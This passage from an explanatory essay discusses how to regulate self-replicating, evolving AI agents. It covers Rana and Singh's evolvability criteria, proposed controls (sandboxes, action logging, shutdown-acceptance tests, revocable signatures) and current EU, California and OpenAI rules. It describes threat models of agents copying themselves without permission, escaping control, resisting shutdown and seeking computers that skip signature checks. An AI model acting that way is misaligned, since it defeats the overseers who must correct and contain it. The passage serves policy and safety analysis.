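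A narrower ban, on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, avoids much of this problem. Boudry endorses their proposal for such a ban, although he disagrees with them about how close the danger is. His objection that precaution sacrifices benefits is weak here, because few people would lose anything useful if agents could not copy themselves onto computers without the owners' permission. The ban would not stop criminals, and Boudry doubts that anyone could foresee every way feral AI might arise.

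### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh argue that regulators first need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable. They would assess five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances of itself without a person
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself
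- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales, user engagement or success at avoiding detection
- whether it has access to a wider environment through browsers, cloud servers, robots or an institution's procedures

The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of these properties, but it runs in a sandbox, which limits its access to a wider environment. A worm that makes only identical copies would look fairly safe in an assessment of evolvability, even if it were spreading out of control. Regulators would therefore need a separate test for persistence.

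Rana and Singh say that assessment is becoming urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. These revisions introduce variation, but selection can act on them only if several copies of the agent inherit different versions.

They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and model variants, and to meet certain conditions before release. Agents could not obtain cloud servers or deploy themselves unsupervised. They would run in sandboxes, an independent system would log their riskiest actions, and developers would test in advance whether the agents accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. Altering a signed file invalidates its signature, so computers that check signatures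 can refuse to run unapproved variants, though an escaped agent could look for computers that don't check.

These precautions are sensible, but most of them are prohibitions. Rana and Singh also call for measurable thresholds but don't give a number for any of them. One possible measure is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody removes it, which determines whether a worm spreads. Testers could estimate this number in an isolated network with realistic defences, then check separately whether inherited differences between copies change the result.

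### Existing rules and company policies

According to Rana and Singh, current frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act don't identify the point at which a single system becomes a population of persistent, changing agents. The Act's preamble does list models that copy themselves among the possible risks of general-purpose AI, but a preamble imposes no duties of its own. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should consider self-replication, among other capabilities, when they look for serious risks.

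California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and causes mass casualties or very costly damage. This requirement covers a model that escapes without evolving, but the law does not limit replication.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI listed autonomous replication and adaptation as a subject for further research rather than among the capabilities with set thresholds that require safeguards. The policy also governs only OpenAI's own models, so it has no effect on an agent built from another developer's published weights.
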